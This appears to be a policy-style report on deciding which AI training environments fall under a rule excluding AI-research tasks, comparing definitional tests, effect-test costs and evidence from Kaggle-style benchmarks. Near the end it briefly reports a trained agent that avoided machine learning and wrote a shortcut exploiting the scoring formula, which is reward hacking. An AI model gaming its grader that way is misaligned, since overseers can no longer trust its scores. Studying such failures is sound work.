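Debugging is a borderline case because its classification depends on the project. It counts as research if it happens before the end of experimental development, but not if it is routine work on an existing system. A programmer could therefore correct the same kind of error in two programs and be doing research in only one of them.

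The manual's line would work poorly for an exclusion rule. Most machine learning engineering applies known methods. Claude Opus 4.5's run on PostTrainBench, for example, required no technological advance, so it would count as routine under the manual, even though the rule is meant to remove this kind of practice. The manual's line would also count a task that required a new encryption method as research, even though the task has nothing to do with building AI.

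Uncertainty is also hard to define for a training task. The person who wrote the task often knows that a solution exists, and the grader may depend on that solution, but the agent does not know whether its attempt will succeed. Classifying by project works for a statistical office, but it makes little sense once a supplier has separated a task from its original project. The agent learns much the same from fixing a date bug whether the faulty function came from a payroll system or from the logging code of a language model's training run.

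### "Specially designed" in US export controls

Export officials have to decide which ordinary-looking parts belong with controlled equipment. US regulations list many controlled items, such as military aircraft, together with parts "specially designed" for them. Since October 2013, the Commerce Department's Export Administration Regulations have defined "specially designed" by a two-step procedure that exporters call catch and release.

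The first step catches an item if its development gave it properties "peculiarly responsible for achieving or exceeding" the controlled performance. It also catches any part, accessory or software for use in or with a controlled item. Taken alone, this second clause would cover every bolt in a fighter aircraft. The second step therefore releases various parts, including:

- fasteners and other very common items, such as screws, washers and wire;
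- parts equivalent in function, performance, form and fit to one used in an uncontrolled product that is or has been in production;
- parts developed for both controlled and uncontrolled products, or for general use with no particular product in mind.

Suppose a manufacturer makes a metal bracket for a military aircraft. The first step catches the bracket, however simple it is. The second step can release it if a civil airliner in production uses an equivalent bracket. If only the military aircraft uses such a bracket, and the manufacturer developed it for that aircraft alone, it remains controlled. The screws that hold it in place are not controlled in either case.

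This procedure suits training tasks better than the Frascati line does. A company could first apply the exclusion rule to every task that contributes to building or improving a general-purpose language model. It could then exempt tasks equivalent to ones in ordinary software work, along with a short list of tasks too common to be worth arguing about, such as installing a package or correcting documentation.

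The table shows how four of the definitions would treat the environments discussed so far, assuming the export-control version protects general-purpose language models of any size. It omits the company thresholds because they don't classify tasks.

| Environment | Fable 5 limit, June wording | AI research as Chan and colleagues measure it | Frascati research | "Specially designed" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
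| Repair the day count in a date library | No | Yes, as in SWE-Bench | No | No |
| Predict hospital readmissions | No | Yes, as in MLE-Bench | No, if known methods suffice | No |
| Post-train a small language model | Unclear | Yes | No, if known methods suffice | Yes |
| Speed up a language model's training run | Yes, at least for large models | Yes | Only if it needs a technical advance | Yes |
| Remove duplicates from pretraining text | Yes | Yes, as dataset work | Only if it needs a technical advance | Depends on its other uses |

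The last row shows the weakness of catch and release. Search engines and archives also need to remove duplicate pages, so a company could argue that the skill is general and the task should be released. The same argument would release a good deal of work on computing clusters and numerical kernels, which scientists use as well as AI companies. Such releases are acceptable in export control because a foreign buyer could usually get an equivalent civilian part anyway. They are harder to justify under the exclusion rule, since an agent that learns to remove duplicates from an archive can apply that skill directly to pretraining text.

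The regulations also require an exporter who says that a part was developed for general use to have documents from the time of its development that show this. A company could similarly require its suppliers to record, when they build each environment, where the task came from and what its author meant it to teach. Without such a record, staff would have to guess each task's purpose from its files, and they would have an incentive to guess that a useful task was meant for general use.

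## Five tests for classifying a training environment

Catch and release sets the order in which staff work, but they still have to recognise which tasks contribute to building a model. They could apply five tests, which look at the task's topic (the subject test), what the agent hands in (output), what raises the score (reward), what the agent has to learn (skill), and what training on the task does to the agent's ability at AI research (effect). These labels are specific to this reference.

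Three short tasks show where the tests disagree.

- The date bug: a machine learning library misreads dates such as 03/04/2026 when it loads a data file, and the agent has to repair the parser. The grader runs the library's tests.
- The trend line: the agent gets ten years of river temperatures, fits a straight line and reports the change per decade. The grader checks that the reported figure is within 1% of the right one.
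- The small network: the agent tunes a neural network that identifies faulty pumps from 20 sensor readings. The score is the network's accuracy on pumps held out from training.

The rule's purpose gives no reason to exclude the date bug or the trend line. The small network is harder to classify. Nobody building a frontier model needs a pump classifier, but to train one the agent has to choose a learning rate and notice when the network is memorising its training data. It would have to do both when training a language model too.

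The table shows the results of applying each test literally and counting every learned model, as the broad rule does. The narrow rule counts only general-purpose language models, so under it the output and reward tests would both admit the small network.

| Test | Date bug | Trend line | Small network | What the reviewer needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Exclude | Depends on the library | Exclude | Instruction and file list |
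| Output | Exclude | Admit | Exclude | Instruction, and the files that the grader inspects |
| Reward | Admit | Admit | Exclude | The grader's code and some scored attempts |
| Skill | Admit | Admit | Open to dispute | A list of skills, and attempts by the agent |
| Effect | Too small to measure alone | Too small to measure alone | Too small to measure alone | Many training runs |

### Subject

In the subject test, a reviewer looks at the task's topic, its vocabulary and the libraries in its sandbox. A program can easily do this for thousands of environments, but the test excludes some tasks it should admit and admits some it should exclude. It would exclude the date bug because of where the parser is located. Its decision on the trend line would depend on whether the sandbox came with a machine learning library or a spreadsheet, although the line would be the same. If it considered only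 the topic, it would also fail to exclude RSI-Dojo's medical tasks.

There is some evidence that resemblance is a poor guide to what changes a model. *LoRIF* (2026) compared ways of finding the training examples that most influence a language model's answer to a question. One method picks examples whose internal representation in the model resembles the question's. Another uses gradients, which show the direction in which each example pushes the model's weights. A language model rated the examples picked by resemblance as more relevant (2.83 out of 5, compared with 2.49). But one more training step on those examples raised the answer's probability much less than a step on the examples picked by gradients (0.144 compared with 0.546 on the paper's measure).

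Those examples were fine-tuning text, not agent tasks. A third method, the paper's own, did best on both counts, so relevance has some value. The subject test can pick out tasks for a closer look, but it isn't good enough to exclude them.

### Output and reward

In the output test, the reviewer checks whether the agent hands in a learned model, data for one, or software that trains one. A straight line fitted to data is a learned model with two parameters, but in the trend-line task the agent hands in a sentence about a river, so the test does not exclude the task. If the instruction had asked for the fitted line as a file to use in forecasts, the test would exclude the task, even though the agent would have done the same work.

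Under the output test, a literal reviewer would count the date bug fix as machine learning engineering because it repairs part of a training library. The export-control release for equivalent parts solves this, since payroll software needs a date parser that does the same job. A worse problem is that the test misses some work the rule is meant to exclude. If an agent has to read the logs of a language model's failed training run and write a memo on the cause, the test would let the task through because its output is prose, even though the work is diagnosing a failed training run.

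In the reward test, the reviewer checks whether the score would rise if a learned model got better. The reviewer can imagine swapping in a better model, leaving the rest of the agent's work unchanged, and running the grader again. In the trend-line task, a curve that predicted next year's temperatures more accurately would not raise the score. A model must also count as better if it takes less time or compute to train or run. Otherwise the reward test would allow the task of speeding up a language model's training run.

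Graders that mix several checks need more care. Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026) trained a coding model with such a grader in *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*. On tasks that involved changing an existing program, the agent scored zero if it broke anything that already worked. Otherwise, its score was the share of the requested checks it passed.

Suppose a task has twelve such checks and only one concerns a model's accuracy. If eight attempts all pass the eleven ordinary checks and four of them also pass the accuracy check, those four score 1 and the others score 0.917. The GRPO formula, which compares attempts with one another, turns these scores into advantages of +1 and −1. The accuracy check therefore accounts for the whole update, even though it is only a twelfth of the score.

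Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's guide to reinforcement learning, likewise advises checking what each part of a reward contributes, because a part with a small weight can dominate if it varies a lot. So the reviewer needs a batch of scored attempts as well as the grader's code. The dominant part can also change during training. Early on, the ordinary checks may produce most of the differences in score, but once the agent passes them every time, only the accuracy check still produces any.

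### Skill

The skill test comes closest to the rule's purpose. The reviewer identifies what an agent must learn from the environment that it would not learn from permitted ones. The date bug adds nothing, since the leap-year task teaches the same things. The trend line also adds nothing if ordinary data analysis is permitted. The small network adds practice at tuning a network, though an agent that has read a hundred textbooks on the subject may have little left to learn. Trial attempts help by showing whether the agent already gets full marks every time.

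The reviewer also needs a list of skills, but existing lists are too coarse. Luo and colleagues sort environments by eight kinds of ability, one of which covers repairing software repositories, querying databases and operating a desktop computer. Chan and colleagues include writing and debugging code in their four stages of AI research, so even the date bug would match.

Finer labels may be worth the effort. *Beyond Simply Environment Scaling* (2026) chose training environments by the abilities they covered and avoided ones that duplicated or conflicted with one another. The resulting agent's score on unfamiliar environments rose by 40.3% from its starting score, compared with 25.3% without the check for duplicates. This suggests that judgements about which environments teach the same thing can identify real overlap, although the paper aimed to improve an agent, not to withhold a skill from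 it.

Another approach is to compare an agent's attempts before and after training. Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering*, did this for 103 tasks that a model solved only after training on office work. They describe four habits that improved: choosing the right immediate goal, building an accurate picture of the situation, keeping to the original requirements, and checking the result. All four appeared in both office and software tasks. For example, the share of software attempts in which the model ran a formal test rose from 37.5% to 73.3%, although the training included no software engineering.

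Ritchie and colleagues worked out the four habits while reading the attempts, and they read only those in which the trained model had succeeded, so the list is more an interpretation than a finding. But it does show how the skill test could exclude too much. Checking one's work is essential in machine learning engineering, but a reviewer who counted it as an excluded skill would have to exclude office work as well. The skill test should therefore set aside habits that almost any long task would teach.

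The skill test can also be circular. If two disputed environments are nearly the same, a reviewer could admit each because the other teaches the same skill, and the agent would train in both. To prevent this, "elsewhere" should include only environments that staff have already admitted on other grounds.

### How to run an effect test

The effect test replaces the reviewer's judgement with a measurement. The company trains several copies of the agent with a disputed group of environments and several without it, then compares them on AI research tasks that none of them has practised. *LatentGym* (2026) uses half of this design, training a model on three of four small environments, such as hangman and word ladders, and testing it on the fourth. An effect test also needs copies trained with the group, to measure the group's effect.

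The two arms of the experiment have to match in other respects. If the company only deleted the group, the copies without it would also get less training. *LoRIF* notes this problem in its own experiments, where deleting text from the training set also reduced the number of training steps. It is better to replace the group with permitted tasks of similar length and difficulty. The effects of general habits then largely cancel out, because the copies in both arms practise them. Ritchie and colleagues had no comparison of this kind, and they acknowledge that they can't tell which features of the office tasks caused the improvement.

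PostTrainBench could supply some of the held-out tasks, but not all. If the disputed group resembled PostTrainBench, the experiment would mostly show that agents improve at what they practise. The company also needs plenty of held-out tasks, because a small set gives an imprecise estimate. In the experiment by Mehta and colleagues, the model solved 1 of the 20 tasks in the SWE-Marathon benchmark before training and 5 after, a gain of 20 percentage points with a 95% confidence interval from −3.2 to 42.3.

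Both arms must be tested the same way, with settings and measures fixed in advance. Mehta and colleagues' starting model had a published score of 31.0% on the coding benchmark DeepSWE, but it scored 26.5% when they ran it themselves with the same scaffold. Verma describes a trained model that scored 16.7 points above its starting model when it answered directly, but 23.6 points below when it reasoned first.

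A single training run in each arm would prove very little. Sahu and Pandey (2026), in *Teach it to stop, not just to click*, repeatedly retrained an agent that operates websites and measured why its results varied. Almost none of the variation came from the evaluation, and at most 10% came from the random seed. The rest came from the training data sampled and from differences between supposedly identical runs. They estimate that, with variance like theirs, a single-run improvement of the size usually published would have the wrong sign about a third of the time.

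*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) changed only the seed and found that training runs varied about twice as much as the usual sampling error would suggest. This seems to give the seed a larger role than Sahu and Pandey do, but changing the seed also means running the training again, so the result probably includes variation that would occur even with the same seed. An effect test should vary the choice of tasks within the group as well as the seed.

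Verma gives the standard formula for how many runs each arm needs:

n ≈ 2σ²(1.96 + 0.84)² / Δ²

Here Δ is the true difference in score that the company wants to detect, and σ is the standard deviation of scores across runs of the same recipe. The other two numbers give an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. In Verma's small-scale experiments, σ was about 5 percentage points. The table uses that value and the estimate Barber and Denain cite of $2,400 in computation per task. It assumes a group the size of RSI-Dojo (281 tasks).

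| Difference to detect | Runs in each arm | Computation for both arms |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 16 | About $22 million |
| 3 points | 44 | About $59 million |
| 2 points | 99 | About $134 million |

Testing the agents is cheap by comparison. Rank and colleagues estimate that one pass through all 28 PostTrainBench pairings costs up to $840 for graphics processors, plus about $35 to $910 in fees for most of the agents' models. Testing 32 agents would therefore cost at most $56,000. A leading AI company could afford an effect test for a few important groups, but hardly for hundreds.

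The number of runs needed falls quickly when the effect is larger or the runs vary less. RSI-Dojo raised its larger model's score by about 17 points, and two or three runs in each arm would probably reveal a difference that big. *ML-AutoResearch* (2026), which trained agents on automatically generated machine learning research tasks, used three training runs, which would be enough to detect a difference of about 11 points if its runs varied as much as Verma's. Verma also reports a set-up with a third of the usual standard deviation, which cut the runs needed from 56 to about 6. A company could also save money by using a smaller agent, but it would have to assume that the larger one learns the same things.

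The effect of a single environment is too small to measure in practice. Mehta and colleagues trained on 1,700 tasks and gained 4.7 points on the 731 tasks of SWE-Bench Pro, with an interval from −0.2 to 9.7, so even the effect of the whole set was not quite distinguishable from zero. If each training task contributed equally, one task would add about 0.003 points. By Verma's formula, detecting that would take around 50 million runs in each arm.

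*LoRIF* measured the effect of removing single examples, but it had to train a tiny language model 2,550 times to test just 50 examples. Its gradient-based predictions, which don't require retraining, had an average correlation of only about 0.4 with the measured effects. *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning* (2023) had already found that random variation in training often obscures the effect of a single example.

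*Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) points out that the same data can produce different models, and that some examples change the spread of outcomes without changing the average. A company that trains several versions and keeps the best should therefore compare the best runs in each arm as well as the means.

A company that wants to keep a group of environments has an incentive to do too few runs, because a small experiment will usually show "no significant effect". To prevent this, the company should set a margin beforehand, such as 5 points, and admit the group only if the top of the confidence interval is below that margin. If the true effect is zero, meeting this standard takes about the same 16 runs in each arm.

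### Why limits on compute or data don't work on their own

A simple numerical limit may be more appealing than an effect test because a program could check it. For example, a company might exclude every task that uses more than five GPU-hours or a million rows of data.

Limits on computation make sense for training runs because people worry about the resulting model, which generally becomes more capable with more computation. In a training environment, the company discards the model the agent builds and keeps the agent, which can learn a lot from a small exercise. *Synthetic Sandbox for Training Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2026), for instance, used practice tasks with only 50 to 200 data samples and still raised its agents' medal rate in Kaggle competitions by 20.3 to 66.9%. Suppliers already have a commercial reason to shrink tasks, since an agent must attempt each one many times.

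A limit would also exclude harmless work. A weather simulation can use hundreds of GPU-hours without involving a learned model. If the river's thermometer took a reading every five minutes for ten years, fitting the trend line would require just over a million rows, so the limit would exclude it. The same limit would allow the small network, which trains in under a minute on data from a few thousand pumps.

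The draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) limits the computation used for training but defines restricted research separately, mainly by its likely effect on AI capabilities or on the resources needed to develop them. It also restricts training methods designed to get around the limits. A task's size can still be a useful warning sign. If a task needs 500 graphics processors, a reviewer should look at it whatever its title, because an agent has few other chances to practise running a job that large.

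### The order of the tests

A company with thousands of environments can classify most of them with the tests that take little work and run the effect test only on groups that are still in dispute.

1. A program searches each instruction, sandbox and grader for machine learning terms, libraries and model files. Staff admit environments with no match, after checking a random sample by hand.
2. A reviewer applies the output and reward tests to the rest. If both point to a model that the rule covers, the reviewer excludes the environment. If neither points to any learned model, and the task doesn't concern the training of a covered one, the reviewer admits it. Everything else goes on to the next step.
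3. Two reviewers separately apply the skill test. They admit the environment if they can name one, already admitted at an earlier step, that teaches the same skill. They exclude it if the agent would learn something specific to building covered models.
4. If the reviewers disagree or can't decide, staff put the environment in a group with similar ones. The group stays out of training unless the company runs an effect test and the result falls below the margin.

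The program would flag the date-bug task because of the library. At step 2, the output test points to training software but the reward test doesn't point to a model, so the task goes to step 3, where the leap-year task is a reason to admit it. The trend-line task is admitted at step 1 or step 2.

The broad rule excludes the small network at step 2. The narrow rule doesn't cover a pump classifier, so under that rule the task goes to step 3. There, one reviewer might say that tuning any network is practice for tuning a language model, and the other that the agent learned all this from textbooks. In that case, the task would join a group of similar ones at step 4.

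The procedure is slowest where reviewers have the most doubts, and excluding disputed groups of environments by default will sometimes deprive the agent of useful practice. But the default at least places the burden of the effect test on the party that wants the environments.

### Purpose and skill as matters of degree

The strongest objection to this procedure is that reviewers must give yes-or-no answers about things that come in degrees. For example, a series of tasks on one machine learning library might be to repair its date parser, repair the code that loads training data, repair the optimiser, make the optimiser faster, and invent a better optimiser for language models. An agent would learn a little more about building AI from each task than from the one before, so wherever reviewers draw the line, the tasks on either side will be much alike.

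The draft treaty has the same difficulty, because its rules depend on judgements of degree. It restricts improvements in training methods that would increase capabilities "significantly" or reduce the necessary computation "dramatically", and it exempts research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, if the research doesn't advance general abilities. An official body has to class each restricted activity as controlled or prohibited.

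Staff have to draw a line somewhere, even if the reasons for a decision are a matter of degree, because an environment is either in the training set or out of it. A doubtful call on one environment does little harm, because one environment hardly changes the agent. The degree matters for large groups of environments, and there the effect test measures it in points and compares it with a margin that the company has set beforehand.

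This seems right but incomplete. A thousand environments that each teach a little can together teach a lot, and reviewers who judge them one at a time might admit them all. The company would have to count the environments it admits at step 3 and occasionally run an effect test on all of them together. It could also cap their number, which would create something like the treaty's "controlled" category. If the doubtful tasks made up most of the training set, the objection would hold in practice, because the company would send most of its environments to the most expensive test.

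## Data analysis and Kaggle-style predictive modelling

The term "data science" covers work on datasets ranging from calculating an average to training a neural network, so it is little help in applying an exclusion rule. *Measuring Data Science Automation* (2025), a survey of tests for AI assistants, places MLE-bench, a set of 75 Kaggle competitions, in the modelling part of data science. Researchers who measure the automation of AI research count the same benchmark as evidence about AI research. Separating three kinds of task is more useful: describing data and testing hypotheses, fitting classical predictors to tables, and training neural networks on images or text.

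### One dataset, three tasks

Random Acts of Pizza, one of the 75 competitions, uses Reddit posts in which people ask strangers for a free pizza. Each record contains the text of the request, facts about the person's account, and whether someone sent a pizza.

**Describing and testing.** Suppose the agent has to find out whether long requests succeed more often than short ones. Of 2,000 short requests 440 succeeded (22%), and of 2,000 long ones 560 did (28%). If length made no difference, the standard error of the gap would be

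√(0.25 × 0.75 × (1/2000 + 1/2000)) ≈ 0.014, or 1.4 percentage points.

The gap of 6 points is 4.4 times as large, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The grader checks the reported gap and the conclusion. The agent doesn't need to hold any data back or search over settings. If it tried twenty hypotheses, though, it should allow for one looking significant by luck, which is similar to the reason for holding data back in the other two tasks.

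**Fitting a classical predictor.** The agent now has to predict which requests will succeed. It turns the text into word counts, adds the account facts and fits a model, such as logistic regression, which converts a weighted sum of the inputs into a probability, or gradient-boosted trees, a series of small decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it. The score is the AUC, the probability that the model ranks a random successful request above a random unsuccessful one, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking.

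The agent fits the model on part of the training data and measures its AUC on the rest, called the validation split. It then tries other features, tree depths and learning rates, and keeps whatever scores best. It also has to check for leakage, meaning inputs that give away the answer but would be missing in real use. This dataset has a serious leak, a field that names the person who gave the pizza. OpenAI's *MLE-bench* documentation warns that the field makes perfect prediction trivial and recommends dropping the competition. The best solutions from a small agent that Yang and colleagues trained had an average AUC of 0.663. *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* (2026) gives the gold-medal threshold as 0.979, so the top human teams had probably found this leak or another one.

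**Training a neural network.** Instead of counting words, the agent could fine-tune a small pretrained language model on the requests. It would have to choose a learning rate, fit the model into GPU memory, and stop training when the validation score began to fall. Supervised fine-tuning in post-training involves the same steps.

| | Describe and test | Classical predictor | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
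| Experiment loop | Seldom needed | Yes, often seconds per run | Yes, often minutes or hours per run |
| Validation split | Not needed | To compare models | To compare models and decide when to stop training |
| Leakage check | Only for duplicate or miscoded records | Remove the giver's name | The same, and check whether the pretrained model has seen the posts |
| Hyperparameter search | None | Tree depth, number of trees | Learning rate, batch size, number of passes through the data |

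The instruction often lets the agent choose between the last two methods, since a Kaggle grader scores only a file of predictions. The agent may also combine them. In a competition to distinguish icebergs from ships in satellite radar images, Huawei's research agent *ScienceFlow* (2026) first trained neural networks. When they stopped improving, it fed their saved outputs into boosted trees. Validation loss fell from 0.1100 to 0.0597 over the whole run. A reviewer who wanted to admit classical modelling but exclude neural networks would have to control what the sandbox contains as well as read the instruction.

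### MLE-bench and its current scores

Kaggle competitions are easy to turn into environments because, as *Assembling Insights for Agentic Machine Learning Engineering Systems* (2026) describes, they all have the same parts: a task description, data, a metric, a computing environment and a submission format. To build *MLE-bench*, Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024) started with 5,673 finished competitions, excluded those run by the Kaggle community, and screened the other 586 by hand for relevance to modern machine learning engineering. They kept 75 and rated 22 of these low in complexity, meaning that an experienced engineer could produce a sensible solution in under two hours, excluding training time. These 22 form MLE-bench Lite.

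The agent has 24 hours and one graphics processor. It must train a separate model to make the predictions rather than write down its own guesses. The grader compares the result with the human leaderboard and awards medals by Kaggle's thresholds. In a competition with more than 1,000 teams, bronze requires a place in the top 10% and silver requires a place in the top 5%. The main score is the share of attempts that win any medal.

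In October 2024, the best agent won medals in 16.9% of attempts. *ScienceFlow* reached 70.2% in August 2026 using DeepSeek-V4-Flash. A February 2026 entry on OpenAI's leaderboard scored 77.8%, but its developers acknowledged using leaked test labels. The best entry there without known leakage scored 61.3%. On MLE-bench Lite, several systems have reached about 80%.

Medal rates are a rough measure. In *MLE-World* (2026), one agent won gold twice as often as another (11.8% versus 5.9%), yet it produced valid submissions less often and ranked about 10 percentile points lower on average. One competition accounted for 17 of the study's 31 gold medals.

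They also depend heavily on the scaffold. *Why Solve It Twice?* (2026) describes an agent that saves what it learns from each competition as reusable skills. Its medal rate on MLE-bench Lite was 40.9% with no saved skills and 77.3% after it had accumulated them. As with post-training, a scaffold could therefore restore some of the ability that a company had kept out of training.

### Kaggle competitions as training environments

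MLE-bench was designed for testing, while *MLE-Dojo* (Qiang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025) is also meant for training. It contains more than 200 competitions, 150 for training and 50 for evaluation. The agent can request information, run code, see errors and scores, and revise its solution. The competitions came from MLE-bench, from Kaggle directly, and from DSBench, a benchmark of data science agents. DSBench supplied 74 of them, so a company that allowed everything labelled "data science" would also allow a good deal of predictive modelling.

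Reinforcement learning on these tasks is slow because every attempt trains models. *Synthetic Sandbox for Training Machine Learning Engineering Agents*, published by a team at Meta in April 2026, addresses this with SandMLE, a system that generates new tasks from 60 MLE-bench competitions. The original competitions average about 4 million data samples each, while the new tasks have only 50 to 200. Average code execution time fell from 196 seconds to 14.

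Language models generate each task in four roles. The first extracts a competition's structure and invents a new setting for it. The second writes a program that generates the data, the third builds the grader, and the fourth writes the instruction. In one case, the models turned a competition on identifying animals in photographs into a task on classifying road damage from a moving vehicle. A program drew 147 road images, assigned the damage labels by a hidden rule based on features such as edges and contrast, and blurred the images to imitate motion. Automatic checks kept 912 of the 1,200 initial tasks, with 848 for training and 64 for validation. Nearly half use images and a quarter use tables. Healthcare is the most common setting, at 25%.

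The reward gives partial credit:

r = 0.1f + 0.3v + 0.1m + 0.2b + 0.2s + 0.1g

Here f is the share of steps in the required format. The other letters equal 1 if the submission is valid (v), beats the median (m), or reaches bronze (b), silver (s) or gold (g), and 0 otherwise. An agent that keeps to the format and beats the median but misses bronze gets 0.5. Without partial credit, when the team rewarded only format and gold, the largest agent's medal rate was 13.6% instead of 27.3%.

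The team trained three sizes of Qwen3 with GRPO and tested them on MLE-bench Lite, whose competitions were not among the 60 seeds. For comparison, they also trained copies to imitate Claude 4.5 Sonnet's work on the seeds.

| Agent | Medal rate before training | After imitation | After SandMLE | Relative gain over imitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 13.6% | 13.6% | 22.7% | 66.9% |
| Qwen3-14B | 18.2% | 18.2% | 22.7% | 24.7% |
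| Qwen3-30B | 13.6% | 22.7% | 27.3% | 20.3% |

The relative gains make the effect sound larger than it was. With 22 competitions, the 66.9% gain means five medals instead of three, and each of the other two gains is one extra medal. Every rate corresponds to a whole number of medals out of 22, so the figures apparently come from one run of the benchmark.

The results on 62 tasks from MLE-Dojo are better evidence. The score is HumanRank, which is 1 − p/N for an agent placed p-th among N entries, averaged over two leaderboards and multiplied by 100. In MLE-Dojo's own scaffold, SandMLE raised the 30B agent from 29.12 to 38.56 and the 14B agent from 9.62 to 12.55. In the AIDE scaffold, the gains were only 2.7 and 0.1 points.

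A program generated the data and the hidden rules, so the agents can hardly have learned anything about real roads or patients. They must have learned more general habits, such as building a working pipeline and revising it after an error. The 30B agent produced a valid submission in 68% of the competitions before training and in all of them afterwards.

Yang and colleagues used a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-3B, on 12 MLE-bench competitions. They solved two problems with the reward. First, a one-second program can run a hundred times as often as a hundred-second one, so it produces far more updates in the same period. On the pizza task, training settled on a logistic regression that ran in under a second (AUC 0.64), although a slower random forest did better (0.65). They corrected this by multiplying each update by its program's running time. Second, a program that failed at the last step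 scored no better than one that failed at the first. A fixed copy of the model therefore inserted print statements into the agent's code, and each stage the program completed earned 0.1.

The small model's best of 128 final attempts beat Claude 3.5 Sonnet, working in the AIDE scaffold, by 22% on average, and it had the best score of all the agents compared in 8 of the 12 competitions. But Yang and colleagues trained a separate copy for each competition, for one to three days on eight graphics processors, and tested it on that same competition. Their results show that reinforcement learning can find a good solution to one problem, but not that the agent became a better machine learning engineer. They leave generalisation to new tasks for future work. In one competition, where the task was to extract the phrase that carried a tweet's sentiment, the agent trained without partial credit learned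 to avoid machine learning and wrote a text-matching shortcut based on the scoring formula.

The best support for the practice premise in this area comes from a more recent paper, *MLExpert* (Du, Shi and colleagues, 2026), which trained Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on old Kaggle competitions and scientific tasks, after removing any that overlapped with its tests. Training began with imitation, followed by reinforcement learning with a reward after each experiment. The model's medal rate on MLE-bench Lite rose from 37.9% to 72.7%, or from about 8 of the 22 competitions to 16. In the same scaffold, the much larger GPT-5.6 Sol scored 77.3%. *Sage-A1.5* (2026), an agent for a wider range of scientific and engineering work, was trained partly on tasks from the same source, so at least one developer already mixes Kaggle tasks into broader training.

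### How much of it is AI research

The main reason to exclude Kaggle modelling is that it gives agents practice in the experimental loop of AI research, much as PostTrainBench does. Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues chose the competitions in MLE-bench to reflect the everyday skills of engineers at frontier labs, and they name three skills that carry over to AI research: preparing large datasets, managing long training scripts and debugging weak models. They also expected that a model able to solve a large fraction of MLE-bench, as agents now do, could probably carry out many open-ended machine learning tasks.

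Developers of Kaggle agents often describe their work in similar terms. *AI Research Agents for Machine Learning* calls systems that compete on MLE-bench "AI research agents", and Du, Shi and colleagues present their work as a step towards recursive self-improvement. These descriptions are weak evidence, since researchers have an incentive to make their work sound important. *MLExpert* is stronger evidence because it also got better at improving agent scaffolds, which is part of building AI systems. However, its training included general coding and tool use, so the Kaggle tasks may not have caused the improvement.

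But predictive modelling is also ordinary work for people who have nothing to do with frontier AI. Hospitals predict readmissions, banks estimate the risk that borrowers will default, and statistical offices fill in missing survey answers. Agents still need practice at some of this. *ReX-MLE* (Kenia, Zhang and Rajpurkar, 2026) tested agents based on GPT-5, Gemini and Claude on medical imaging challenges, and most submissions ranked in the 0th percentile against human experts. Those models are no longer the latest, but the gap was very large, and a broad exclusion rule would prevent training on such tasks, which is the most direct way to close it.

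Kaggle also leaves out much of what makes large models hard to build. The organisers supply the problem, clean data and a metric, whereas in real AI research, as Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues acknowledge, finding the data and the metric is part of the problem. *FML-bench* (2025) similarly criticises MLE-bench for emphasising data pipelines, running experiments and formatting submissions, perhaps at the expense of understanding machine learning. Some of the skills are specific to competitions. For example, the agent in *AutoMLGen* (Du, Yan and colleagues, 2025) finishes by combining its best solutions into an ensemble. That is cheap with small models, but running several large language models to answer each question would usually cost too much. A frontier developer also has to predict the result of its largest training run from smaller runs, because it can't repeat the largest one a hundred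 times with different settings. An agent learns very little about making such predictions by fitting boosted trees in a few seconds.

The argument from the loop is weaker for classical predictors than for neural networks. Compared with optimisation tasks in general, fitting a classical predictor mostly adds habits such as validation, checking for leakage and watching for overfitting, which textbooks cover thoroughly. An agent that fine-tunes a language model on pizza requests learns the same habits and also gets some practice with post-training tools.

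### Whether Kaggle skill predicts skill at post-training

Measurement could settle the question, but the evidence so far is indirect. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026) points out that most work on automated AI research measures progress within a single problem and doesn't examine whether experience carries over to other problems.

One can at least compare models with scores on both kinds of benchmark. The table combines results from *MLExpert* and *ScienceFlow* with the PostTrainBench results discussed earlier.

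| Model | Medal rate on MLE-bench Lite | PostTrainBench score |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 37.9% | 13.08 |
| GPT-5.5 | 72.7% | 27.80 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 77.3% | 36.23 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 80.3% | 19.58 |

The first three models rank in the same order on both benchmarks. General ability would produce that order even if practice at one kind of task didn't improve performance on the other. DeepSeek-V4-Flash breaks the pattern, since it has the highest medal rate of the four but a PostTrainBench score only a little over half that of GPT-5.6 Sol. The scaffolds differ, and *ScienceFlow* allowed twice as much time as *MLExpert*, so the medal rates aren't strictly comparable. Still, DeepSeek-V4-Flash had a specialised scaffold for both benchmarks but did well on only one.

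Detailed results from Yu and colleagues show how badly an agent that does well on Kaggle can do at post-training. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, in an ordinary scaffold, had to improve four small base models at competition mathematics. With 30 problems per model, or 120 in all, the base models solved two, the models the agent trained solved one, and the developers' own versions solved 35. This is an extreme case, because agents have had the most trouble with competition mathematics.

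*MMPostTrainBench* (2026) extends post-training to models that handle images, audio and video. Agents running in tools such as Claude Code and Codex did poorly there too. In 52.1% of the 48 combinations of agent and task, the average result was worse than the untrained base model's, and the largest average gain was 0.73 percentage points.

The difference probably arises because a Kaggle competition comes with labelled examples, whereas an agent doing post-training has to find or produce its own, often by having a stronger model write them. Practice at fitting models to prepared data wouldn't teach an agent to do this.

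There is also some evidence that practice on machine learning tasks carries over to language model training. *ML-AutoResearch* describes agents that trained on 555 generated machine learning research tasks and then received the training script of a small language model. They consistently proposed better settings than the baseline at the first attempt. The training tasks were broader than Kaggle competitions, and choosing settings is one of the easier parts of training a language model. But it is the part that most resembles Kaggle work, so one would expect some transfer there.

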